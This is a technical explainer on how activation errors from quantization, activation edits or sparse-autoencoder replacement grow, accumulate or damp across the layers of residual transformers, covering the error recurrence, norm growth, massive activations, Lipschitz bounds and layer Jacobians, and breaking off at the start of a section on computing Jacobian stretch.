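# How activation errors grow, add up or damp across the layers of a residual transformer

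## How a residual transformer carries an error from layer to layer

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each token's vector, and this running sum is the token's residual stream. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

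An activation error is the difference between the vector that reaches a layer and the one that would have reached it in the original model. A researcher who edits an activation to change the model's behaviour causes an error deliberately. An engineer who quantizes the model (stores its weights with, say, 4 bits each instead of 16) causes a small one in every layer. Interpretability researchers cause errors when they replace an activation with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that imperfectly rebuilds the activation from a few learned directions. All of them need to know how an error made at one layer affects later layers. A 1% error at layer 3 might grow to 30% by layer 30, stay at 1%, or nearly disappear, and its size at layer 3 isn't enough to predict which will happen.

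### The residual stream and normalization

Most open models today follow the design of Meta's Llama family, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention computes a weighted mix of information from the current token and the ones before it, and the MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Sun and colleagues count each part as a separate block, so Llama 2 7B, usually described as having 32 layers, has 64 blocks in their count.

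Let h_l stand for the residual stream that enters layer l, and f_l(h_l) for everything the layer computes from it, attention and MLP together. The layer adds this output, its write, to the stream:

h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Strictly, h_l must stand for the vectors of all the tokens stacked together, because attention mixes them. An error at one token can therefore spread to later tokens, but not to earlier ones.

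Each layer adds what it writes to the residual stream, so the final stream is the starting vector plus every layer's writes. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so a later layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

Layers do not work on the raw stream, however. In the usual "pre-norm" arrangement, the model normalizes the copy of the stream that enters each attention or MLP part and leaves the stream itself alone. The common method in recent models is RMSNorm, which rescales a vector h with d coordinates to a fixed length:

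RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation. Both usually also apply a learned scale to each coordinate. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an output matrix. This produces the logits, one score per possible next token, which a softmax converts into probabilities.

Normalization has two consequences for errors. An error that merely lengthens a token's vector, without turning it, makes no difference to the attention or MLP part that comes next, since the normalized copy is the same. Any other error loses force in proportion to the length of the stream. Differentiating the formula above shows both at once. A small change δ in h changes the normalized vector by

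(√d / ‖h‖) · (δ minus its component along h)

so the same absolute error shifts a layer's input half as much when the stream is twice as long. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, make the same observation about the forward pass: what the next part of the network computes depends on the direction of the stream far more than on its scale.

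The final stream is a sum of writes, so the logits can be split into one contribution per write. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) does this, with all the terms sharing a single scale factor from the last normalization. The split correctly accounts for the writes in one run of the model, but it does not show how later writes would change if an earlier one did. An error in layer 3's write can alter the writes of layers 4 to 31, because each of those layers computes its write from a stream that includes layer 3's.

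### The error recurrence

Put a hat on everything in the altered model, so that ĥ_l is the altered stream and f̂_l the altered layer (identical to f_l wherever nobody has touched the layer). The perturbation at layer l is δ_l = ĥ_l − h_l. Subtracting the original update from the altered one gives

δ_(l+1) = δ_l + f̂_l(ĥ_l) − f_l(h_l)

The two writes on the right differ for two reasons, a different layer and a different input. To separate the reasons, add and subtract f̂_l(h_l), which is what the altered layer would write if its input were clean:

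δ_(l+1) = δ_l + [f̂_l(ĥ_l) − f̂_l(h_l)] + [f̂_l(h_l) − f_l(h_l)]

The last bracket is the source error ε_l, the new error that layer l introduces by itself. The middle bracket is the layer's response to the error it inherited. When δ_l is small, this response is close to J_l δ_l, where J_l is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that tells how a small change in the input changes the output. That leaves

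δ_(l+1) ≈ (I + J_l) δ_l + ε_l

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection and carries the old error forward untouched. J_l holds everything the layer does about it.

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (Xu, 2026) uses the same add-and-subtract step. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W, it gives the exact error as the sum of four terms: the inherited error δ, the response Wδ, the source error ΔW·h, and an interaction ΔW·δ between the weight error and the inherited error. A first-order formula can drop the interaction because it is the product of two small errors. Taking J_l from the altered layer instead of the original one keeps it. At 2 or 3 bits per weight, neither error is all that small, so the linear formula is less reliable.

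Three layers are enough to see what happens over depth. Starting from a clean stream,

δ_3 ≈ ε_2 + (I + J_2) ε_1 + (I + J_2)(I + J_1) ε_0

and in general, for a model with layers 0 to L−1,

δ_L ≈ the sum over l of (I + J_(L−1)) … (I + J_(l+1)) ε_l

Each layer after l multiplies the source error from layer l by its own matrix, so the first layer's error passes through all the later layers and the last layer's error reaches the end unchanged. An edit at a single place is the special case with only one nonzero source term. Expanding the product in front of ε_0, (I + J_2)(I + J_1), gives I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1. These terms are the error carried straight through, layer 1's response to it, layer 2's response to it, and layer 2's response to layer 1's response. With thirty layers there are about a billion such paths, so it is better to measure the product than to reason about the individual terms.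 Xu replaces each matrix with the largest factor by which it could stretch any vector, which turns the formula into a worst-case bound made of the product of these factors.

The derivation does not require the steps to be layers. *WM-Quant* (2026) derives the same recurrence for a quantized world model, a network that predicts an environment's next state from its current one and is then run on its own predictions. Its steps are points in time, and its recurrence has no identity term I because there is no residual connection.

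### Growth, addition and damping

The gain g_l of a layer is the factor by which it changes the length of the inherited perturbation, ‖(I + J_l)δ_l‖ / ‖δ_l‖. Suppose the layer's response J_l δ_l is r times as long as δ_l, and makes an angle θ with it. Then the law of cosines gives

g_l² = 1 + r² + 2r cos θ

If a layer's response is 0.3 times as long as the error, the gain is 1.044 when the response is at right angles to the error, 1.18 when the cosine between them is +0.5, and 0.89 when it is −0.5. A response in an unrelated direction therefore makes the perturbation slightly longer. The perturbation shrinks only when the cosine is below −0.15.

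The three regimes follow.

- **Multiplicative growth**: gains stay above 1 over many layers, so early errors compound and dominate the total.
- **Additive accumulation**: the products of (I + J) matrices do little to the errors, which arrive at roughly their original sizes and sum.
- **Damping**: later layers write against a direction because that direction is present in their input, and the error shrinks.

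The regime can vary within a model because J_l depends on the token, the context and the layer. A single J_l can also stretch an error in one direction and shrink it in another. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe all three outcomes as quantization errors cross layers, and find weaker amplification in larger models.

Retention, unlike gain, measures only how much of the perturbation remains along its original direction. In the right-angle case above, retention is exactly 1 but gain is more than 1, because the layer adds a new component perpendicular to the error. Later layers can also cancel the perturbation completely along its original direction while the components added in other directions remain.

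Measuring J_l requires disturbing the stream, because comparing h_l with h_(l+1) doesn't show how a layer responds to an error. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the activations at one layer correlate strongly with those at the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. This suggests that each layer's write is small compared with the stream, but a small write can still change steeply when the stream is disturbed, so J_l may be large.

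### The formula that leaves out the Jacobian

Some papers on quantization use a simpler rule, in which the error at any layer is the sum of the errors introduced before it. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, starts from the correct update, h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l), but in the quantized version rounds the layer's output on the clean input h_l, so the altered layer is never applied to the altered stream. Subtracting the two updates then gives a plain sum, implicitly dropping the response term. Kaliaperumal then adds the variances of the source errors, which also requires them to be uncorrelated.

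The experiments in that paper do not test the rule. They show that naive 8-bit quantization of BERT-base, an older model, cuts its accuracy on a question-answering task from 89.66% to 54.33%, and they track activation statistics by depth in the unquantized model. (BERT also normalizes after each addition instead of before each part, so even the starting update is only loosely its own.)

*RDQ* (Singh, 2026) makes the mistake more visibly. Its equation for the quantized stream feeds the corrupted input to the layer, but the next line sets the quantized stream equal to the clean stream plus the sum of all earlier source errors. That follows only if the layer's write is the same on the corrupted input as on the clean one, which in the notation above means J_l is zero in every layer. The mistake doesn't undermine the paper's quantization method, which runs the already-quantized early layers and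 fits each later layer to the inputs it actually receives. But the formula is hard to reconcile with the paper's measurements. Under plain 3-bit rounding, the drift grows exponentially with depth, and a plain sum can grow that way only if the source errors themselves do.

Leaving out the Jacobian can be reasonable if its size has been checked. *Error Propagation Mechanisms and Compensation Strategies for Quantized Diffusion* (2025) checks it for SDXL, an image generator that removes noise from a picture in many steps. The paper first includes the Jacobian in the equation and measures its contribution. It finds that the simple carry-over term typically accounts for more than 95% of the effect, and explicitly drops the rest.

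For language models, by contrast, the available measurement is evidence against setting J to zero. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) split the change in each layer's write in Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, into the two terms derived above, the response to inherited error and the new error from the rounded weights. The two had comparable magnitudes, and the response accounted for 99.9% of the tendency of the change to oppose the inherited error. Setting J to zero in such a model therefore discards a term about as large as the one it keeps, along with nearly all of the damping. An additive estimate could still come close to the right total by chance, if growth in some directions offset damping in others.

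### An example with 32 layers

A 32-layer example shows how much the regimes differ. Each layer introduces a source error of length 1 and has the same gain g. If all the errors point the same way, the total at the end is 1 + g + g² + … + g³¹. If their directions are independent, the errors are almost at right angles to one another in a space of thousands of dimensions, so their squared lengths add up. The last column shows how a single error from the first layer changes over the next 31 layers.

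| Gain per layer | Total, aligned errors | Total, independent directions | Single early error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 | 75 | 14.6 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

Raising the gain by 5% per layer increases the aligned total from 32 to 75, and lowering it by 5% reduces the total to 16, though a change that small is hard to see in any one layer. The directions of the errors matter at least as much. At a gain of exactly 1, the total is 32 if the errors are aligned but only 5.7 if they are independent. A model with damped errors that all point in the same direction therefore ends up with a larger total error (16) than one with undamped, independent errors (5.7).

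The size of the final error is thus poor evidence of whether errors grow or damp across layers. Growth with independent errors and damping with aligned errors would both give a total of about 15. Injecting a single error early on distinguishes the two, because its final size is 4.5 under growth and 0.2 under damping.

The regime also determines which layers most need precision. At gain 1.05, the first sixteen layers contribute 69% of the aligned total, so any extra bits should go to them. At gain 0.95, they contribute 31%, and the aligned total never exceeds 20, however many layers the model has.

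In real models, the gain varies, and the source errors differ in size and are not perfectly aligned, so the example gives only a rough idea of what to expect.

### Absolute and relative error

So far "size" has meant the length of δ_l. The relative error, ‖δ_l‖ / ‖h_l‖, can behave differently because the norm of the residual stream, ‖h_l‖, usually grows with depth.

This happens because a write that points along the stream, or at right angles to it, lengthens the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a write shortens the stream only if it points against it by a sufficient margin. In Qwen3-32B, Chen and colleagues found a positive cosine between stream and write in 65.6% of layers.

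In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41, as measured in 2023 over dozens of prompts. Over those 36 layers, the stream becomes 4.9 times as long, so an error of constant length shrinks to about a fifth of its initial size relative to the stream, even though no layer corrects it. If the stream in the 32-layer example also grows by 4.5% a layer, the single error at gain 1 falls to 26% of its initial relative size by the end. At gain 1.05, the error becomes 4.5 times as long, but its relative size rises by only 16%.

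The 4.5% figure fairly describes growth per layer for ordinary tokens in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but it can't be carried over to other models. Even for GPT-2 XL, *The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models, gives a ratio of 510 between the last-layer and first-layer norms. Growth of 4.5% a layer over the whole depth would give a ratio of about 8, and reaching 510 takes roughly 14% a layer. The 4.5% figure covers only the middle of the model and leaves out the first token position, whose norm follows a different curve, while the survey's ratio includes the ends of the model, where growth can be much faster. The survey also reports that its values for the same model differ between measurement setups.

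The survey's ratios vary widely between models, from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B, and show no correlation with parameter count. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The total growth reported for Qwen3-8B-Base is only 4.4, which a factor of 1.326 would produce in about five layers. Over all 36 layers of the model, the same factor would give an implausible ratio of about 26,000. Growth rates are therefore best measured in the model being studied, over the layers of interest.

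Chen and colleagues derived an exact recurrence for the relative error that shows where norm growth comes in. Let R_l be the relative error, u the layer's original write and Δu the total change in that write. Then

R_(l+1)² − R_l² = [ ‖Δu‖² − ‖u‖²R_l² + 2⟨δ_l, Δu⟩ − 2⟨h_l, u⟩R_l² ] / ‖h_(l+1)‖²

The angle brackets are inner products, which are positive when two vectors point broadly the same way. The first term is the error in the new write, and the second is the dilution from the write's own length. The third is negative when the change in the write opposes the inherited error, which is damping. The fourth reduces the relative error when the write points along the stream and so increases its norm. In Qwen3-32B, damping cancelled 63.4% of the sum of the first two terms over all layers, and norm growth cancelled 18.4%, mostly late in the model. A little under a fifth of the sum remained in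 the final squared relative error.

Relative error better reflects the effect on the output than absolute error does. The final normalization divides by ‖h_L‖ before the model computes its logits, so a fixed absolute error moves the logits less when ‖h_L‖ is larger. Relative error also matters for the layers in between, because they normalize their input too. *LoaQ* (2025) shows that in a quantized model, the squared error in the raw stream keeps accumulating with depth, while the squared error after RMSNorm stops growing past a certain layer. A plot of the raw error alone would therefore make the model look worse than it is.

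Relative error can fall simply because the stream grows, so determining whether later layers correct an error also requires its absolute length. The source errors grow too if each layer rounds its write to a fixed relative precision and the writes lengthen by the same 4.5% per layer as the stream. In that case, with aligned errors and a gain of 1, the total relative error over 32 layers is 17.5 times the relative error that each layer introduces, compared with 32 times if the norm did not grow.

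Some newer designs change the recurrence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated sum by the square root of the number of attention and MLP parts so far. At part n, this multiplies the old stream by √((n−1)/n), so the recurrence must multiply the inherited error by the same factor. The inherited error shrinks slightly at each step, but the inherited signal shrinks in the same proportion, so the rescaling does not by itself improve the relative error. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other designs that limit norm growth, including Peri-Norm, which normalizes each block's output again before adding it, and Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. With parallel streams, δ_l must include the errors in all of them, and a mixing matrix replaces I.

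### Massive activations

Both measures of error depend on vector lengths, which a few coordinates can distort in most large language models. These coordinates, called massive activations, are far larger than the other coordinates of the residual stream. One widely used definition requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median at that layer. McClendon and colleagues note that these thresholds do not suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. Massive activations appear at very few tokens, typically the first in the text, and their values barely vary between inputs.

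Sun and colleagues traced extreme activation values through the layers. One or two early blocks write these values into the residual stream. The blocks in between contribute only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same coordinates, so the values barely change. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64 writes the extreme values and block 62 removes them.

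A single very large coordinate makes the relative error much smaller. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates, each of size 1, which has length 64. An error of length 6.4 is then a relative error of 10%. If one coordinate is set to 1,000, the vector's length becomes 1,002 and the same error is only 0.64%, although it disturbs the other 4,095 coordinates as much as before. When a late block removes the large coordinate, the relative error returns to 10%. On a plot of relative error by depth, this looks like sudden growth near the end of the model, even though the error itself has not changed.

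Cosine similarity has a similar problem. Two vectors that share the coordinate of 1,000 have a cosine of about 0.996 even if everything else in them is unrelated. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five "rogue" dimensions dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed, the dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most. A reconstruction that gets a few dominant coordinates right can therefore have a cosine of 0.99 with the original activation even if much of the rest is wrong.

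Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. This works well for a dimension that is large at every token. It does less for massive activations that occur at only one position, because they barely affect an average over all tokens. In that case, it is safer to report the first token separately and use the median over the remaining tokens.

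A large coordinate affects the absolute error less, because it cancels in the subtraction ĥ_l − h_l if it is the same in both models. But if the error changes a coordinate of 1,000 by just 1%, that change has length 10, which is more than the entire error of 6.4 in the example. A mean squared error over all tokens may then mostly measure this change.

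## Bounding the growth in the worst case with Lipschitz constants

The 32-layer example assumed a gain for each layer. An upper limit on the gain can sometimes come from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. To find one for a function f, look for the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y in a chosen set. This K is the function's Lipschitz constant on that set. For a smooth function on a ball, or on the whole space, it equals the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

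When one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the pair is at most the product of their constants. An MLP with two weight matrices and a GeLU between them therefore has a constant of at most ‖W_in‖ × 1.13 × ‖W_out‖, because the slope of GeLU never exceeds about 1.13. The gated MLPs in the Llama family multiply two functions of the input, so their slope increases with the size of the input and they have a finite constant only on bounded inputs.

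### Normalization

With its learned scale γ, RMSNorm turns a vector x into √d · γ ⊙ x/‖x‖, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A small error δ affects x/‖x‖ in two ways. It changes the numerator, which contributes δ/‖x‖. It also changes the length in the denominator by x·δ/‖x‖, which contributes −x(x·δ)/‖x‖³. Adding these and restoring the scale gives the Jacobian, which *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) derives in the same form:

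J_norm = (√d / ‖x‖) · Diag(γ) · (I − x xᵀ / ‖x‖²)

This is the previous section's formula with the learned scale included. The last bracket removes the part of the error along x, and the factor in front, √d/‖x‖, is 1 divided by the root mean square of x's coordinates.

In the earlier example of a massive activation, the longer stream therefore shrinks both the error and the signal in the other coordinates almost 16-fold.

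The formula is a first-order approximation, but it is only modestly inaccurate for moderate errors. According to *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026), the omitted part scales with the square of the relative error. At a relative error of 10%, it is at most about 1% of the normalized vector's length.

Near zero, however, the bound fails. A tiny vector x and its opposite −x are almost identical, yet RMSNorm sends them to points 2√d apart. To avoid dividing by zero, implementations add a small constant c to the mean square before taking the root. This caps the Lipschitz constant at max|γ|/√c, as *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) shows for LayerNorm. With γ = 1 and a typical c of 10⁻⁵, the cap is 316. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a cap √d times larger because its formula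 adds the constant to the squared length instead of the mean square. With 4,096 coordinates, the difference is 64-fold, so it is worth checking which version the code uses.

A guarantee for every possible input has to use 316, even if the coordinates of the real stream have a root mean square near 1 and the true factor is also near 1. Ruling out very short streams allows a factor of √d divided by the shortest remaining length, but the guarantee then covers only streams at least that long.

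### Attention

The softmax that turns attention scores into weights has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 for any number of tokens, so it does not amplify errors in the scores. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) include this bound in their survey of earlier work in *Chaos in reason*. Attention can still amplify errors when it computes the scores, which are products of one token's vector with another's.

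Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Their argument already works when each token is a single number. Take three tokens with values 0, s and −s, and let token i give token j a weight proportional to exp(x_i x_j). For the first token all three scores are 0, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. The slope of that output with respect to the token's own value is the variance of the tokens under those weights plus the token's weight on itself:

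2s²/3 + 1/3

The slope is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. At s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57, because its weight on the token at 100 doubles to 67% while its weight on the token at −100 falls to 9%. Since s has no upper limit, no finite K works for all inputs.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, L2 attention, bases each weight on the squared distance between query and key instead of their dot product. In the example, the tokens at s and −s then get weights of exp(−s²) relative to the first token's weight on itself. Their contribution to the variance is proportional to s² · exp(−s²), which approaches zero as s grows, so distant tokens can no longer make the slope grow without limit. The full version must also use the same matrix for queries and keys, because with two unrelated matrices the Lipschitz constant can again be infinite.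 The resulting bound grows with the number of tokens N no faster than √N log N. The bound does not apply to existing language models, which use dot products.

Those models do normalize the inputs to attention, though, so the inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for n token vectors of length at most R. For one attention head it is

K ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

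where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. For the masked attention in text generators, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Either way the bound grows like the square root of the sequence length.

The square root appears, for example, when all n tokens attend to the same token. Ignoring the effect of V, an error of length 1 in that token appears in all n outputs, and the stacked vector of these errors has length √n. No single output has a larger error than the original one, so √n does not measure amplification at the last token, which matters if only the prediction there is of interest.

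For extremely long inputs, the tighter bound is ‖V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²), which does not depend on length. If ‖A‖R² were 1, this bound would be the tighter one beyond 58 tokens. But Castin and colleagues found that a closely related quantity, which is a lower bound on ‖A‖R², is of the order of 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2. When ‖A‖R² is 100, the length-independent bound is already around 10⁸⁹ (for ‖V‖ = 1), so only the square-root formula matters for real texts.

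That formula also gives a large bound. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 1,000 tokens, it is about 11,000, or 5,500 with masking. Castin and colleagues also proved that, under realistic conditions, the worst unmasked input amplifies errors by a factor of at least √(n − 1)/2, which is about 16 here. The worst case therefore does grow with the square root of the number of tokens, but these two results leave the constant in front of the square root uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

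They then computed the local constant, the norm of the Jacobian at one particular input, for passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT, and in GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly like n^(1/4). On inputs that they built to be difficult, it grew at the √n rate. In pretrained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the normalized token vectors were longer in longer passages. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed, but it means the n^(1/4) rate doesn't hold for all trained models. The tests also stopped at 100 tokens, so they don't show how the constant grows in passages of 100,000.

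### The product bound

In a pre-norm model, an attention or MLP part responds to the normalized stream, so its constant gets multiplied by max|γ| · √d/‖x‖ for the shortest token vector in the set. If the attention part has a constant K_a and the MLP part K_m, the whole layer stretches an error by at most (1 + K_a)(1 + K_m). Write this as 1 + K_l. The error recurrence and the triangle inequality then give

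‖δ_(l+1)‖ ≤ (1 + K_l) ‖δ_l‖ + ‖ε_l‖

and applying this from the first layer to the last gives the bound that Xu states as a theorem:

‖δ_L‖ ≤ the sum over l of ‖ε_l‖ · (1 + K_(l+1)) … (1 + K_(L−1))

Here K_l must hold for the altered layer, for example the one with rounded weights, because that layer receives the altered stream.

The table evaluates the bound for 32 layers with equal K and source errors of length 1. The last column shows how much the early error would grow if every layer's response had its maximum length K but were at right angles to the error.

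| K per layer | Bound on one error from the first layer | Bound on the total from all layers | One early error, right-angle responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 19 | 201 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3,400 | 14,800 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion | 46,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10³² | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ |

The bound is already useless at K = 1. Suppose each layer introduces an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the stream's length, about the rounding error of a single 32-bit number, and the stream's length stays the same. The bound then allows a final error about 256 times as long as the stream, so it can't rule out that an ordinary 32-bit run of the model produces meaningless output. The attention constants derived above make K much larger than 1. A masked-attention constant of 5,500 in a stream whose coordinates have a root mean square of 10 gives K = 550 (with γ = 1), and the product over 31 layers is about 10⁸⁵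 before counting any MLP.

Most of the excess comes from assuming the worst alignment at every step. A layer amplifies an error by the full factor 1 + K only if the response of its residual branch has the maximum length and points exactly along the error. The product of these factors is reached only if the error leaving each layer lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the sum over l only if all the source errors arrive pointing the same way. Bounding the product of the Jacobians directly would be tighter than multiplying their separate norms, but Kim and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks.

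### The small-gain condition

*Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (Baek, 2026) considers layers whose response to an error is always smaller than the error itself, so ρ = ‖J_l‖ < 1. Under this small-gain condition, I + J_l stretches every vector by a factor between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. The layer's condition number, its largest stretch divided by its smallest, is at most (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), and these bounds multiply over layers.

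With a residual connection, errors can still grow by a factor of up to 1 + ρ per layer, although the condition's name might suggest that they must die out. They would die out if each layer only multiplied them by ρ. The condition also limits how much errors can shrink. At ρ = 0.1, an error that crosses 31 layers ends up at between 0.04 and 19 times its original length. At ρ = 0.3, the range is 0.000016 to 3,400 times, which is too wide to rule out much.

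Baek's bound on the final rounding error does not need the small-gain condition. It has the same form as the product bound, but uses the value of each ρ at the activations of the actual run. This avoids the infinite constant of dot-product attention, but the bound holds only to first order in the rounding precision. In 18 low-precision runs of GPT-2, an estimate based on this bound had an average correlation of 0.37 with the final error, compared with 0.21 when Baek left out the product over later layers. The product therefore helps predict which inputs have larger errors, but a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation and does not measure whether the predicted size is right.

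### Building a bound into the model

If the constants of ordinary models are too large, one could train a model to have smaller ones. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this by capping the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also had to change the architecture. They removed the normalization layers, divided attention scores by the head dimension instead of its square root, and replaced the residual update h + f(h) with a weighted average,

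(N − 1)/N · h + 1/N · f(h)

for a model with N residual blocks. With the usual update, even a block with constant 1 can double an error, as it does if f simply copies its input. With the average, a block with constant 1 leaves the overall constant at 1. Attention keeps to a constant of 1 only while the activations stay small, however, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach good accuracy without relaxing that limit.

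Their larger models have 145 million parameters and learn to predict internet text. The table shows the trade-off.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (normal baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

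A Lipschitz bound of 10 is a useful guarantee, but enforcing it reduces accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline takes a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. That bound is too large to be useful, but the model shows no sign of amplifying errors anywhere near that much. Its largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's, and Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose.

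Small networks perform better under tight Lipschitz bounds. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than its baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although the baseline may have been poorly tuned. An image classifier without attention was as accurate on clean images with a bound of 15 as with a bound of 7,619, and the lower bound made it more resistant to adversarial changes. The bound is a product over layers, which can grow much less over three layers than over 32, so these results are weak evidence about a 32-layer model.

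Another approach limits only the path that carries the stream forward. In Hyper-Connections, the design with several parallel streams, a learned matrix H_l mixes the streams at every attention or MLP part. Even if no layer responded to an error, the product of these matrices could amplify it. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, measured this product in a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams. The signal gain, defined as the largest row or column sum of the product in absolute value, peaked at about 3,000, and the training loss surged at around step 12,000.

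Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) limit the growth from mixing streams by requiring each mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones. Such a matrix never lengthens a vector, and the product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this bound holds at any depth. Suppose two streams exchange 10% of their contents at each step. An error of 1 in the first stream becomes 0.9 and 0.1 after one step and approaches 0.5 and 0.5, which has length 0.71. Mixing does not shrink an error that is equal in both streams.

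With the constraint, the gain peaked at about 1.6 instead of 3,000. It exceeds 1 because the model approximates the constraint with 20 rounds of rescaling columns and rows, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that no finite number of rounds guarantees an exact result. Each round rescales the rows last, so the row sums, which govern the forward pass, are 1. The 1.6 is a column sum, which governs gradients in training. Together, these sums mean that a forward error's Euclidean length can grow by a factor of at most about √1.6, or 1.26.

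This control did not reduce accuracy. The constrained model's final loss was 0.021 lower than that of an ordinary transformer, and it beat the unconstrained version on most benchmarks. But the constraint guarantees far less than a Lipschitz bound on the whole model would. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) specifies that the mixing prevents amplification along the skip pathway, where an ordinary residual stream already has a gain of exactly 1. The constraint does not limit how strongly attention and MLPs respond to an error. Since the model computes each mixing matrix from the streams, an error in the streams also changes the matrix, and the limit on a fixed matrix does not cover that effect.

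A smaller Jacobian can also come partly from scaling down the output. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) proposes passing the normalized vector u through tanh(u/10), which makes the Jacobian norm at most a tenth of RMSNorm's. For coordinates of ordinary size, tanh(u/10) is very close to u/10, so the signal and the error both shrink tenfold, and later weights ten times larger would undo the reduction.

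### Using a worst-case bound in practice

A small bound is valuable because it covers every input in its set and every direction of error, including ones that no test would find. But it is hard to achieve. To guarantee that an error from the first of 32 layers grows at most tenfold, K must average no more than about 0.08 over the 31 later layers, and the attention constants above are thousands of times larger.

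A large bound is not evidence that errors grow. The product bound also cannot show damping, because each layer's factor, 1 + K, is never below 1, even if every layer's update opposes the error. For the same reason, the bound is a poor guide to where precision matters. If each layer introduces an equal error, the bound always attributes the most harm to the first layer, although the last layers contribute more to the total in a model that damps errors.

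The individual factors are more useful than their product. They show that a layer can respond strongly when a token's residual stream has an unusually small norm, when the weight matrices have large norms, or when the context is long. They also help check measurements. If an error grows by more than a factor of 1 + K across a single layer, either the code has a bug or the constant does not apply, perhaps because it was computed from the original weights instead of the rounded ones. Finding out whether errors grow in a particular model requires measuring the response at activations the model produces.

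## Measuring growth near real activations with layer Jacobians

Unlike a Lipschitz bound, which covers every input in a set, a Jacobian describes the response at one input, such as the activations that the model produces for a particular text. In the recurrence, the inherited error is multiplied by I + J_l, written M_l below. Some papers call M_l the layer's Jacobian, and others use the name for J_l. If a layer doesn't respond to errors at all, M_l stretches every vector by a factor of 1 and J_l by a factor of 0, so numbers for one matrix can't be compared directly with numbers for the other.

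### Computing the stretch without the full matrix

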